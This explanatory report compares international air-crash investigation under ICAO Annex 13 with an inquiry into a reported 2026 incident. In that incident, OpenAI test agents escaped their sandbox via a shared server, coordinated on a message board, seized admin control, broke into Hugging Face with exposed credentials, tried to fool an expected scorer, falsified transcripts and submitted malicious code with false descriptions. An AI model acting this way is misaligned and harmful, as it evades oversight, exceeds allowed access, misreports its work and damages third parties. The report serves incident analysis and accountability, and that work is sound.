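# Why AI emergencies are harder than air crashes for states to investigate together

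## How states investigate an air crash together

An air accident investigation is an official inquiry into why an aircraft crashed or nearly crashed, and its purpose is to prevent similar accidents. The country where an airliner crashes is often neither the one where it was registered nor the one where it was designed. A 1944 treaty, with detailed rules dating from 1951, determines which state leads the inquiry and which others have a right to take part. States have no such treaty for artificial intelligence (AI), although an AI model trained in one country can do harm in a dozen others. Whether states could investigate an AI disaster together in the same way depends on conditions that already exist in aviation but that its rules never had to spell out.

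The treaty is the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention after the city where states signed it. It set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Article 26 of the Convention covers accidents in a few lines. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), now in its thirteenth edition, gives the working details.

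### From the crash to the final report

Suppose an airliner designed and assembled by an American company and registered in Jamaica runs off a runway in Guyana, killing one passenger. Under Annex 13, Guyana is the State of Occurrence, Jamaica is the State of Registry, and the United States is both the State of Design and the State of Manufacture. A further role, the State of the Operator, matters when an airline flies an aircraft leased from abroad. A similar accident happened in Guyana on 9 November 2018, involving a Fly Jamaica Airways Boeing 757, and one person died. ICAO's *From Numbers to Data* (2026), a paper on South America by its own staff, lists the final report as published.

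Article 26 requires Guyana to open an inquiry, let Jamaica send observers, and give Jamaica the report and findings. States cannot opt out of these duties, but they can depart from the rest of Annex 13 if they notify ICAO of the difference. Even the duty to follow ICAO's procedure binds a state only "in so far as its laws permit".

Article 26 gives the United States no role, though American engineers probably know more about the aircraft than anyone in Guyana or Jamaica. A 1965 amendment to Annex 13 gave rights and obligations to the state where the aircraft was built, and states whose citizens had died got theirs in 1975. The rules did not cover serious near misses until 1994, and a 2010 amendment made it mandatory to investigate them for all but the lightest aircraft. The system that people now cite as a model for AI took nearly sixty years to reach roughly its present form.

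Guyana must first notify Jamaica, the United States and, for any aircraft of this size, ICAO "with a minimum of delay". It may not hold the message back because some details are missing. Jamaica and the United States reply with what they know about the aircraft and its crew, and name the people they intend to send. Meanwhile, Guyana guards the wreckage. Either of the other states can ask it to leave everything undisturbed until that state's own people have inspected it, and Guyana must comply as far as is practicable.

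Guyana also leads the investigation. Its accident investigation authority, which must be independent of the aviation regulator, appoints an investigator-in-charge with unrestricted control over the wreckage and flight recorders. Guyana may delegate all or part of the work to another state or a regional investigation body, if that state or body agrees. If Guyana neither investigates nor delegates, Jamaica can ask in writing to take over, and after Jamaica, the United States can. If Guyana doesn't reply within 30 days, that counts as permission, but ICAO adds that permission does not necessarily bring access to the site, the wreckage or other evidence inside Guyana. A crash on the high seas has no State of Occurrence, so the State of Registry leads.

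Jamaica and the United States each have the right to appoint an accredited representative, a qualified person who takes part in the inquiry on their behalf and normally comes from their own investigation authority. The representative can bring advisers, and for the United States these can include people whom the manufacturer proposes. What they get is considerable:

- They visit the scene and examine the wreckage.
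- They suggest questions for witnesses.
- They see all relevant evidence, and they are in the room when technicians read out the recorders.
- They join the meetings that deliberate on causes and recommendations.

In return they must give Guyana everything relevant they have, and they may not disclose the inquiry's progress without Guyana's consent. A state that supplies information, facilities or experts on request can also appoint a representative, though Guyana may limit that person to the matters the state helped with. If the dead passenger was Canadian, Canada may send an expert, who has much narrower rights. The expert may visit the scene and receive the facts Guyana has approved for release, news of progress and a copy of the final report.

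An air crash inquiry is a joint investigation, meaning an inquiry into one event in which several states have the right to take part and one of them leads. The other states follow the lead state's work closely enough to notice mistakes, but they do not vote on the findings.

Guyana sends a preliminary report to the participating states and ICAO within 30 days of the accident. Annex 13 also recommends publishing one in the same period if the accident attracts a lot of public attention. Later, Guyana sends a draft of the final report to the other participants, who have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. Guyana must then either amend the draft to reflect the substance of their comments or, if they wish, attach the comments to the report. Only comments about specific technical disagreements can be attached. Jamaica and the United States can therefore put such objections on record,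 but they cannot block the report.

The final report should be public within twelve months "if possible". If it is late, Guyana must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash, describing the progress so far and any safety issues. Guyana can issue safety recommendations at any stage, and a state that receives one has 90 days to say what action it is taking or why it will take none. Investigators have no power to ground an aircraft or change a design, so their influence depends on other people believing the report.

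### What counts as an accident, and the rule against blame

Annex 13 defines an accident by a stretch of time and a threshold of harm. For an aircraft with people on board, the time runs from the moment anyone boards with the intention of flight until everyone has got off. Within it, any of three things makes the event an accident:

- The aircraft, a part of it or its jet blast kills or seriously injures someone.
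- The aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength, performance or handling and would normally need major repair.
- The aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

The text covers borderline cases in detail. A broken arm counts as a serious injury, unlike a simple fracture of the nose, and a stowaway's death outside the cabin does not count. An official in any member state can check the list and know, usually within hours, whether the duties apply.

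A serious incident is an event with a high probability of an accident, and ICAO distinguishes the two only by their outcome. The State of Occurrence must also investigate serious incidents when the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg, roughly the weight of a light twin-engined aeroplane.

The sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Under the definition of "causes", identifying a cause does not assign fault. Courts and prosecutors can run their own proceedings, but separately. The lead state must withhold certain records from them, including cockpit voice recordings and witnesses' statements to investigators, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely harm to this or any future investigation. These records are protected because pilots who expect their words to be used in court will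 say less in future.

Crash investigations are not fully separate from liability cases, because final reports are public and lawyers can read them. ICAO only recommends that states consider keeping the reports, or at least their analysis and conclusions, out of those cases.

### What ICAO changed in March 2026

The State of Occurrence may itself have caused the crash it is leading the investigation into. On 27 March 2026 ICAO's Council, a body of 36 elected member states, adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 to address this problem. ICAO explained that recent accidents with suspected "unlawful interference", aviation's term for acts such as hijacking and sabotage, had raised doubts about whether investigations could proceed independently. Some had stopped early or been handed over entirely to other organisations, and the final report came late or never. The European Commission's *Proposal for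 a Council Decision* (2026), which set out the planned text two months before the vote, was more explicit and gave the downing of aircraft as the example of a conflict of interest.

The amendment makes it clear that a state must finish the safety investigation even if it suspects an attack. It also drops the word "available" from the current rule, which gives investigators unrestricted access to all "available" evidential material. The European Commission warned that states could misread the word as a condition when the data were sensitive.

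New guidance suggests that a state with a conflict of interest delegate the inquiry to another state or a regional body, or invite ICAO or third states to observe, and that it publish verified facts promptly. States could already delegate inquiries, and the guidance is not binding because it is in an attachment. A government whose own missile hit an airliner could still keep the inquiry to itself, though it would look worse for doing so. The changes apply from 23 November 2028, to give states time to alter their laws.

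### How often states finish the job

The system for investigating air crashes works less well than its rules suggest, and any comparison with AI should take that into account. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), the airlines' trade body, found that states had completed reports on only 63% of 203 accidents from 2019–2023. Each accident involved a commercial aircraft of at least 5,700 kg and resulted in a death or heavy damage. The completion rate was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States (Russia and several of its neighbours), 78% in North America, 75% in Europe and 19% in Africa.

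Other counts are lower. *Driving Safety*, a 2025 joint paper by the airline, aircraft manufacturer and pilot associations IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA, put the share at 57% of 269 accidents from 2018 to 2023. ICAO also cites 36%, from Flight Safety Foundation data that include serious incidents. IATA's *Closing the Investigation Gap* (2026) puts compliance below 10% for the anniversary statements meant to cover delays.

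Even investigations of famous crashes can be slow. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. India met the deadline for its preliminary report, according to the Oman Observer's *IATA calls for timely accident reports to boost aviation safety* (2025). In late July 2026, more than a month past the twelve-month target, the Flight Safety Foundation reported that the investigation was still open.

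Many reports fail to appear, partly because of shortages of money and trained people, according to IATA. It also notes that many authorities in the Asia-Pacific region are still part of the ministries or regulators they may need to criticise. Accidents are now so rare (51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025) that, IATA suggests, many states seem to have lost the capacity to investigate them.

Outside help can ease shortages of this kind. ICAO's South American office telephoned or visited every authority in its region with an overdue report, put the results on a public web page, and sent experts to Bolivia and Paraguay to help write up the oldest cases. By August 2026, states there had published 28 of 35 reports, or 80%. Nobody had died in any of the seven unfinished cases on ICAO's list. That may be chance in such a small sample, but states could plausibly be putting off inquiries that no grieving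 family is asking about. If so, it is a discouraging sign for AI, because near misses are the events states can learn from with the least harm.

Politics is also part of the reason some investigations never end in a full public report. Lawyers at DAC Beachcroft observe that a disproportionate share of these investigations concern accidents in conflict zones, or accidents involving suspected hostile acts or intelligence matters. Telephone calls from a regional office are unlikely to resolve such cases.

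Anyone who calls for a cross-border AI version of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US crash investigator, should hold it to a realistic standard. An AI regime that published credible reports on two thirds of serious events would be doing about as well as aviation, which has a treaty and 75 years of practice.

### Six supports and two tests

Even that record rests on six supports, which are easy to overlook because aviation has had them for so long:

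1. A crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, which people from several states can examine side by side.
2. It happens at one place and one time, and on land the place alone decides which state must open the inquiry.
3. Investigators share a mature science of failure, so a fatigue crack in an engine mounting means the same thing to an engineer in Brazil as to one in Japan.
4. Governments, airlines and manufacturers all lose when people are afraid to fly, and this gives even commercial rivals a reason to look for the cause.
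5. A few manufacturers build nearly all large airliners, to standard designs, so a fault in one aircraft is a warning about every other of its type.
6. The Chicago Convention leaves out military, customs and police aircraft, and most inquiries therefore never touch a state's defence secrets.

An AI emergency is a serious event, under way or just past, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, possibly in several countries. It might be a model that breaks into hospital networks on three continents, or one that stops just short of doing so. How much the absence of each of the six supports would matter in such a case depends on whether investigators could find the cause without it and whether the other states would believe their findings.

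An inquiry has to find the cause of a crash and convince other states that its finding is right, and it can succeed at one and fail at the other. A government that has shot down an airliner may know the cause within the hour and still publish a report that no other government accepts. A neutral team that everyone trusts can fail to find the cause if the evidence no longer exists. Much of Annex 13 serves one of these two purposes. The rules on guarding wreckage and reading out recorders help investigators find the cause, while the accredited representatives and the comments attached to the report give other states grounds to believe the result.

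A missing support is a fatal gap if, without it, a joint investigation cannot find the cause or cannot convince the states taking part, regardless of its rules. It is a bridgeable gap if some rule, record or method could replace it without changing what states and companies want. Aviation has had both kinds of problem. Bolivia wanted to finish its old reports but lacked the means, so a year of outside help could make a difference. The problem is different when a state does not want its report written, and the most ICAO could agree on in 2026 was to suggest that such a state let someone else write it.

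## What outside investigators could learn about the Hugging Face breach

The closest that AI has come to an air crash inquiry was in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, let three outside researchers into its offices to study what its AI agents had done. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands and acting on the results. OpenAI had been testing these agents when they escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

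Both companies are based in the United States, and no government, American or foreign, took part in the inquiry, so it was not a joint investigation between states. It is still good evidence of how much outsiders can learn about the cause of an AI emergency, though conditions were better than a foreign state could count on, because OpenAI cooperated and most of the records survived.

### How the agents got out

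The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but all of them fetched software from a shared internal server called Artifactory, where they could see traces of one another. They first used the server to exchange messages and later to reach the internet.

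Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, given a spreadsheet task whose files it cannot reach, tries to get to the internet through Artifactory and fails |
| 12–13 May | Another agent leaves a note on Artifactory asking for a missing file. Others find such notes and add their own |
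| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time an OpenAI team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the ExploitGym agents. Staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic knocks Artifactory offline. Responders find the compromise, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild the server |
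| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and posts them on the board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems until the company cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
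| 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert. OpenAI starts shutting the test down |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are probably investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 29 July | The outside researchers agree terms with OpenAI and start work that evening |
| 26 August | The researchers and OpenAI publish separate reports |

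Within three days the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, taken passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials. OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to discover that its own agents were responsible, whereas an airline knows within hours that it has lost an aircraft.

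OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first seen the breach mainly as a security problem, and later as one of misalignment, in which a model pursues its task by means that its developer did not intend. This classification affects what investigators look for, because a security team traces the openings that let an intruder through and may never ask why the model searched for them.

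### Six days at OpenAI

The three researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

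The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. It also set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July, on the grounds that agents first gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. That left out the first signs in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response, its plans to put things right, and how the behaviour arose in training.

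OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, each recording what an agent read, wrote and did in one run, including its written reasoning. By the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tested how complete this set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the agent that wrote the message for only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

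OpenAI then invited them back for 15 and 16 August and supplied nearly everything. The final evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. When the researchers sampled another 100 messages, they traced 99 to agents in the new set of transcripts. They could check this because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so they could use each to find gaps in the other.

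*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" during the last visit, when the researchers first learned that agents had altered some of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have had a report based on a minority of the evidence, and no rule obliged the company to do more.

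### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated on the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with its usual safeguards on.

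The designers of ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the flaw the agent is supposed to use. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the scoring program they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

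When OpenAI first disclosed the breach, it described models that had gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain the test's solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were instead looking for information about the scoring program. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It classified the first as the main motive in about 60% of cases and the second in about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate, so the figures are uncertain. The finding is still useful for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents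 that already had them.

Working in a group seems to have made matters worse. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent asked the board if it could email a real researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. But across all the transcripts, the researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

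The agents mostly tried to hide their actions from software. In their reasoning, they often considered how to get past the imagined scorer and automated security checks, but rarely how to deceive people. The clearest exceptions were some malicious files and code changes that agents submitted to Hugging Face with bland, false descriptions.

### What the evidence could not settle

The three researchers could not use the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI stated that its own staff had no access either. This was a reasonable precaution after such an event, but it meant that investigators could not run the model again, in the same or a changed situation, to see whether it repeated the behaviour. The researchers also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for datasets and rely on the company's account of how it had assembled them.

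The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. The researchers estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time, then checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also had small gaps, so the set included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

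Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the transcripts that remained, about 7% of the total. All the alterations the researchers found were small trials and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but acknowledged that a skilful enough forgery might be undetectable. Agents could also have altered the board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit it. Wijk and colleagues thought significant tampering unlikely but could not rule it out.

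The researchers saw only one transcript from before the 6 July rebuild, and no copy of the board from that time. They understood from OpenAI that the rebuild had erased the old messages, but OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage. Both statements could be true if the new server started empty and the old contents were archived. OpenAI assured the researchers that they had missed no critical steps. Under Annex 13, the investigator would have controlled that storage and could have examined it.

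The three researchers could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers checked what they could. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that a disguised attack on Hugging Face's code was malicious. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies, but they were not confident that they would have caught them.

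Some basic facts remained unknown. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers suspected that an outside process had killed them but didn't know which one. Someone able to search OpenAI's records freely could presumably have found out.

The agreed scope limited the inquiry more than any of these faults. Wijk and colleagues could explain what the agents did and, with fair confidence, what they were trying to achieve, but could not investigate why this model was so ready to behave that way. One OpenAI researcher told them that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but following this up was out of scope, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from the published text. In its own report, OpenAI adds that the internal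 model had been trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, partly while the first message board was in operation. This training is an obvious possible cause, but no outsider on the inquiry could test whether it was.

The same goes for the missed warnings. OpenAI found its server compromised on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. It says its incident response leaders did not realise at the time that the agents were communicating, and that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. It hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, but they worked in support of its lawyers. Air crash investigators working on these terms would have the cockpit recordings but no right to ask how the airline had trained the pilots or why it had let the aircraft fly again after a fault.

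### The terms compared with Annex 13

| | Air crash under Annex 13 | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators | The lead state's independent authority, with other states appointing their own representatives | OpenAI, which invited METR and Redwood |
| Scope | Whatever bears on the causes of the accident | Seven agreed questions, within dates that OpenAI set |
| Access | Unrestricted control of the wreckage and recorders | Data that OpenAI supplied, without use of the main model |
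| Publication | The lead state publishes, and the others can comment but not block | METR published, after OpenAI had removed non-public information as it saw fit |

OpenAI's involvement does not in itself distinguish this case from an air crash, because crash investigators also need people who know the machine. Boeing and UPS were both official parties to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) hearing on the crash of UPS Flight 2976, selected by the board for their technical expertise. But the board decided who took part in the hearing and on what terms.

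OpenAI had a broad right to redact. As a safeguard, it agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe their scope and terms, and their report opens by saying they believed OpenAI had not removed anything important without acknowledging it. But OpenAI still limited what they could publish. For example, it allowed them to publish only 30 of the more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in their private report to the company.

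OpenAI commented on several drafts by Wijk and colleagues, but they did not see the company's report before both came out. The two accounts differ in places. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the agent searching for Hugging Face credentials on 10 July quickly found two that worked, whereas OpenAI counted 14. There may be an innocent explanation, but states clear up this sort of discrepancy when they comment on a draft crash report.

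The inquiry was quick by aviation standards, publishing a long and candid report 44 days after the attack ended. More than a third of the air accidents in IATA's five-year count still have no final report.

### A precedent, and the calls for a federal investigator

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent inquiries into misaligned behaviour. They praised OpenAI for bringing them in early and for sharing more data when asked. They admitted in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

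The researchers deserve credit for the footnote, but it reveals the report's most serious weakness as a model for states. Crash investigators don't have to worry that a blunt sentence will lose them access to the next wreck. Nothing suggests that the researchers got a fact wrong because of this worry. But a government with reason to distrust OpenAI could still discount any passage that was lenient toward the company, and the researchers have acknowledged that such passages may exist.

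Jackson and Ford's central objection was that OpenAI, which had built the model and let it escape, also chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They gave the company credit for inviting anyone and accepted that there could be legitimate reasons for some of the limits, but they objected to leaving those decisions to OpenAI. Cotra seems to agree. On the day of publication, she wrote that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering for outside scrutiny.

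Official inquiries have since multiplied. Gravestein (2026) reported in *the great misalignment* that fifteen attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all relevant evidence. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that by 3 November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual attorneys general were looking into the breach. California then sued, alleging that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). If a court accepts that number, it will help show whether the breach was part of a pattern, which OpenAI's terms had kept the METR and Redwood researchers from learning.

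Nguyen and colleagues warn that an inquiry that concentrates on how models behaved, and neglects the environment they ran in and the decisions of managers, may end up making the company's defence for it. This criticism of the seven questions seems right. The official inquiries can correct the imbalance, but most of them exist to enforce the law, and engineers without the protection that Annex 13 gives pilots will be careful about what they say. By December, the only US inquiry devoted solely to safety had lacked legal powers, and the several inquiries with such powers also had to consider blame.

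With the right powers, an agency like the NTSB could choose its own staff, follow the evidence back to May, demand the training records and publish without OpenAI's permission. Arnold and Llerena's Guardian article, *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better ‘hugging face’ investigation*, argued for a body capable of full investigations into AI incidents and warned that worse breaches would follow. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported similar calls on 8 September for a new federal investigative agency. Such an agency would still have to make sense of more text than people can read, some of it falsified by the agents under investigation. If the next victim were a hospital network in another country, that country's government would be relying on an American agency's account of an American company, unless it had the right to send its own investigator.

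## Wreckage and flight recorders, compared with logs and weights

The three researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach worked almost entirely from records that OpenAI had made, stored and handed over. Air crash investigators use company records too, but they can check them against the wreckage.

### What wreckage does besides showing what broke

On 1 June 2009 Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. The French and Brazilian navies picked up floating debris, including parts of the covers that enclose the wing-flap mechanism. Two of these parts had marks from the impact. *Interim Report n°2* (2009), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, describes how investigators measured the marks, compared them with an identical aircraft and worked out that the flaps had been retracted.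 The covers were not designed to record anything, but wreckage provides evidence whether or not anyone chose to keep a record.

Wreckage is also hard to alter unnoticed, because the pieces have to be consistent with one another. The galleys of Flight 447 were crushed from above and the floor of the crew's rest area had bent upwards, which pointed to an aircraft falling fast with its wings nearly level. Autopsies in Brazil identified 50 victims, and 43 of them had fractures of the spine, chest and pelvis, consistent with a violent upward force on a seated person. To fake a different crash, someone would have had to change both the debris in France and the medical findings in Brazil so that they still matched.

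Several states can examine wreckage together, because a visiting engineer doesn't need the manufacturer's software to see which way a bracket has bent. After an Air France Airbus A330 crashed, BEA laid out the parts in a hangar in Toulouse by their position on the aircraft. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*, a running public record of the inquiry, lists accredited representatives from Brazil, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Senegal.

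Finally, the manufacturer does not usually control the wreckage. After a crash on land, the state where the aircraft came down normally does. Flight 447 fell in international waters, so France led the investigation as the State of Registry. This was awkward because France was also home to the airline and to Airbus. But a defence ministry test centre examined the debris, supervised by police officers and BEA investigators, and Airbus took part as an adviser.

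### Air France 447 before and after the recorders

The aircraft carried two recorders. One held at least 25 hours of data on about 1,300 measurements, and the other held at least two hours of cockpit sound. Each had a beacon designed to ping for at least 30 days. Ships and a French nuclear submarine listened for the beacons until 10 July 2009 without success.

For almost two years BEA had only the debris, the autopsies and 24 maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent automatically by satellite in its last five minutes. It still learned a lot from them. The aircraft was probably intact when it hit the water, with its nose slightly up. The oxygen masks were still in their containers, which showed that the cabin had not lost pressure. Faulty airspeed readings could explain at least 21 of the messages, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure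 airspeed. The last message arrived at 02:14:26. The aircraft should have sent another by 02:15:14 but didn't, so the flight had probably ended between those times.

None of this explained the crash. BEA had studied thirteen earlier flights on which the airspeed readings had failed in a similar way, and all thirteen aircraft had stayed within their safe limits. In December 2009, BEA reported that the "precise circumstances of the accident, and therefore its causes" were still undetermined.

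A fourth search found the wreckage on 3 April 2011, at a depth of 3,900 metres. The team used remotely operated equipment to raise the recorders in early May, and both were still readable after 23 months underwater. Airbus and Air France had each agreed to pay €1.5 million towards extending the previous year's search, although the recorders might have contained evidence against either company.

BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) could then describe the flight almost second by second. The speed on the captain's display was wrong for only 29 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. During and after that time, the pilot at the controls mostly pulled the nose up. Within a minute the aircraft had left its safe limits, and it soon stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned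 it or identified the stall. The aircraft fell at more than 10,000 feet a minute with both engines working.

The recorders also showed that the stall warning's design had made it misleading, which investigators could not have learned from the crushed galley. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, and it stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

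Before recovering the flight recorders, BEA could recommend longer-lasting beacons and better research into high-altitude ice. Afterwards, it could add that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually or handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the final report named both the ice and the pilots' "inappropriate control inputs". An airline that had relied on the earlier evidence would have changed its probes but not its training.

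Good recordings did not end the argument over who was to blame. In August 2011 the press learned that BEA had removed a recommendation about the stall warning from a draft report, and critics questioned its integrity. BEA said the recommendation was premature and needed more study. The draft had already gone to the foreign investigators and to advisers from Airbus, Air France and the pilots' union, so French officials could not have made the change in secret.

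### MH370, an inquiry without the main evidence

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, a Boeing 777 carrying 239 people from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, disappeared on 8 March 2014. Its main wreckage and recorders are still missing. Two searches up to 2018 covered close to 200,000 square kilometres of seabed, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *MH370 search overview*. AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026) reported that another search had ended that January without result. *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370* (Schuler, 2026) reported in December that Ocean Infinity had started searching again.

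The investigators estimated the aircraft's path into the southern Indian Ocean from brief automatic contacts with a satellite, most of them hourly, and parts of its wings washed up on distant shores. But the *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) by the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370 concluded only that someone had probably steered the aircraft off its route by hand. The investigators found no plausible technical failure that fitted what had happened, but without the wreckage they couldn't rule one out. They also couldn't rule out interference by a third party, and said they were "unable to determine the real cause".

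Malaysia sent its draft report to authorities in seven other countries. Six commented, including those of China, the United States and Australia, and Malaysia incorporated their comments. The states did what Annex 13 asks of them at the drafting stage, but without the wreckage or the flight recorders, the joint investigation still could not find the cause.

The report also records that the battery in the data recorder's beacon had expired. This may have made no difference, given how far away the first searches were. Still, equipment that only investigators need can fail unnoticed until they need it, and so can a logging system.

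### Five kinds of AI evidence

An AI emergency may leave no physical debris, but it can leave a great deal of data. The most useful kinds are in the hands of different organisations:

| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | Could the AI system have altered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The developer or deployer | Often only weeks, and some contracts rule out storage altogether | Yes, if it can write to the storage |
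| Server logs | Whoever runs each server, including cloud companies | As long as the operator chooses | Yes, if it gains administrator control |
| Weights | The developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight | Until the last holder deletes them | Running the model does not change them, but an agent could replace or delete a stored copy within its reach |
| Training data and records | Mainly the developer | As long as the holder chooses | Partly, because developers also train models on AI output and AI feedback |
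| The victim's own logs | The victim and its suppliers | As long as they choose | Yes, if it breaks in far enough |

All five can in principle be copied exactly, although a full set of training data may be too large to move easily.

Transcripts are the richest source of evidence, but they can disappear quickly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they normally stored nothing.

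A transcript can show that an agent asked a website to do something without showing what the website did. To find that out, investigators need the server's logs, which may belong to a company with no other connection to the case. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the state of each outside tool before, during and after an agent uses it. But the user has some of the relevant information, such as which accounts they let the agent into.

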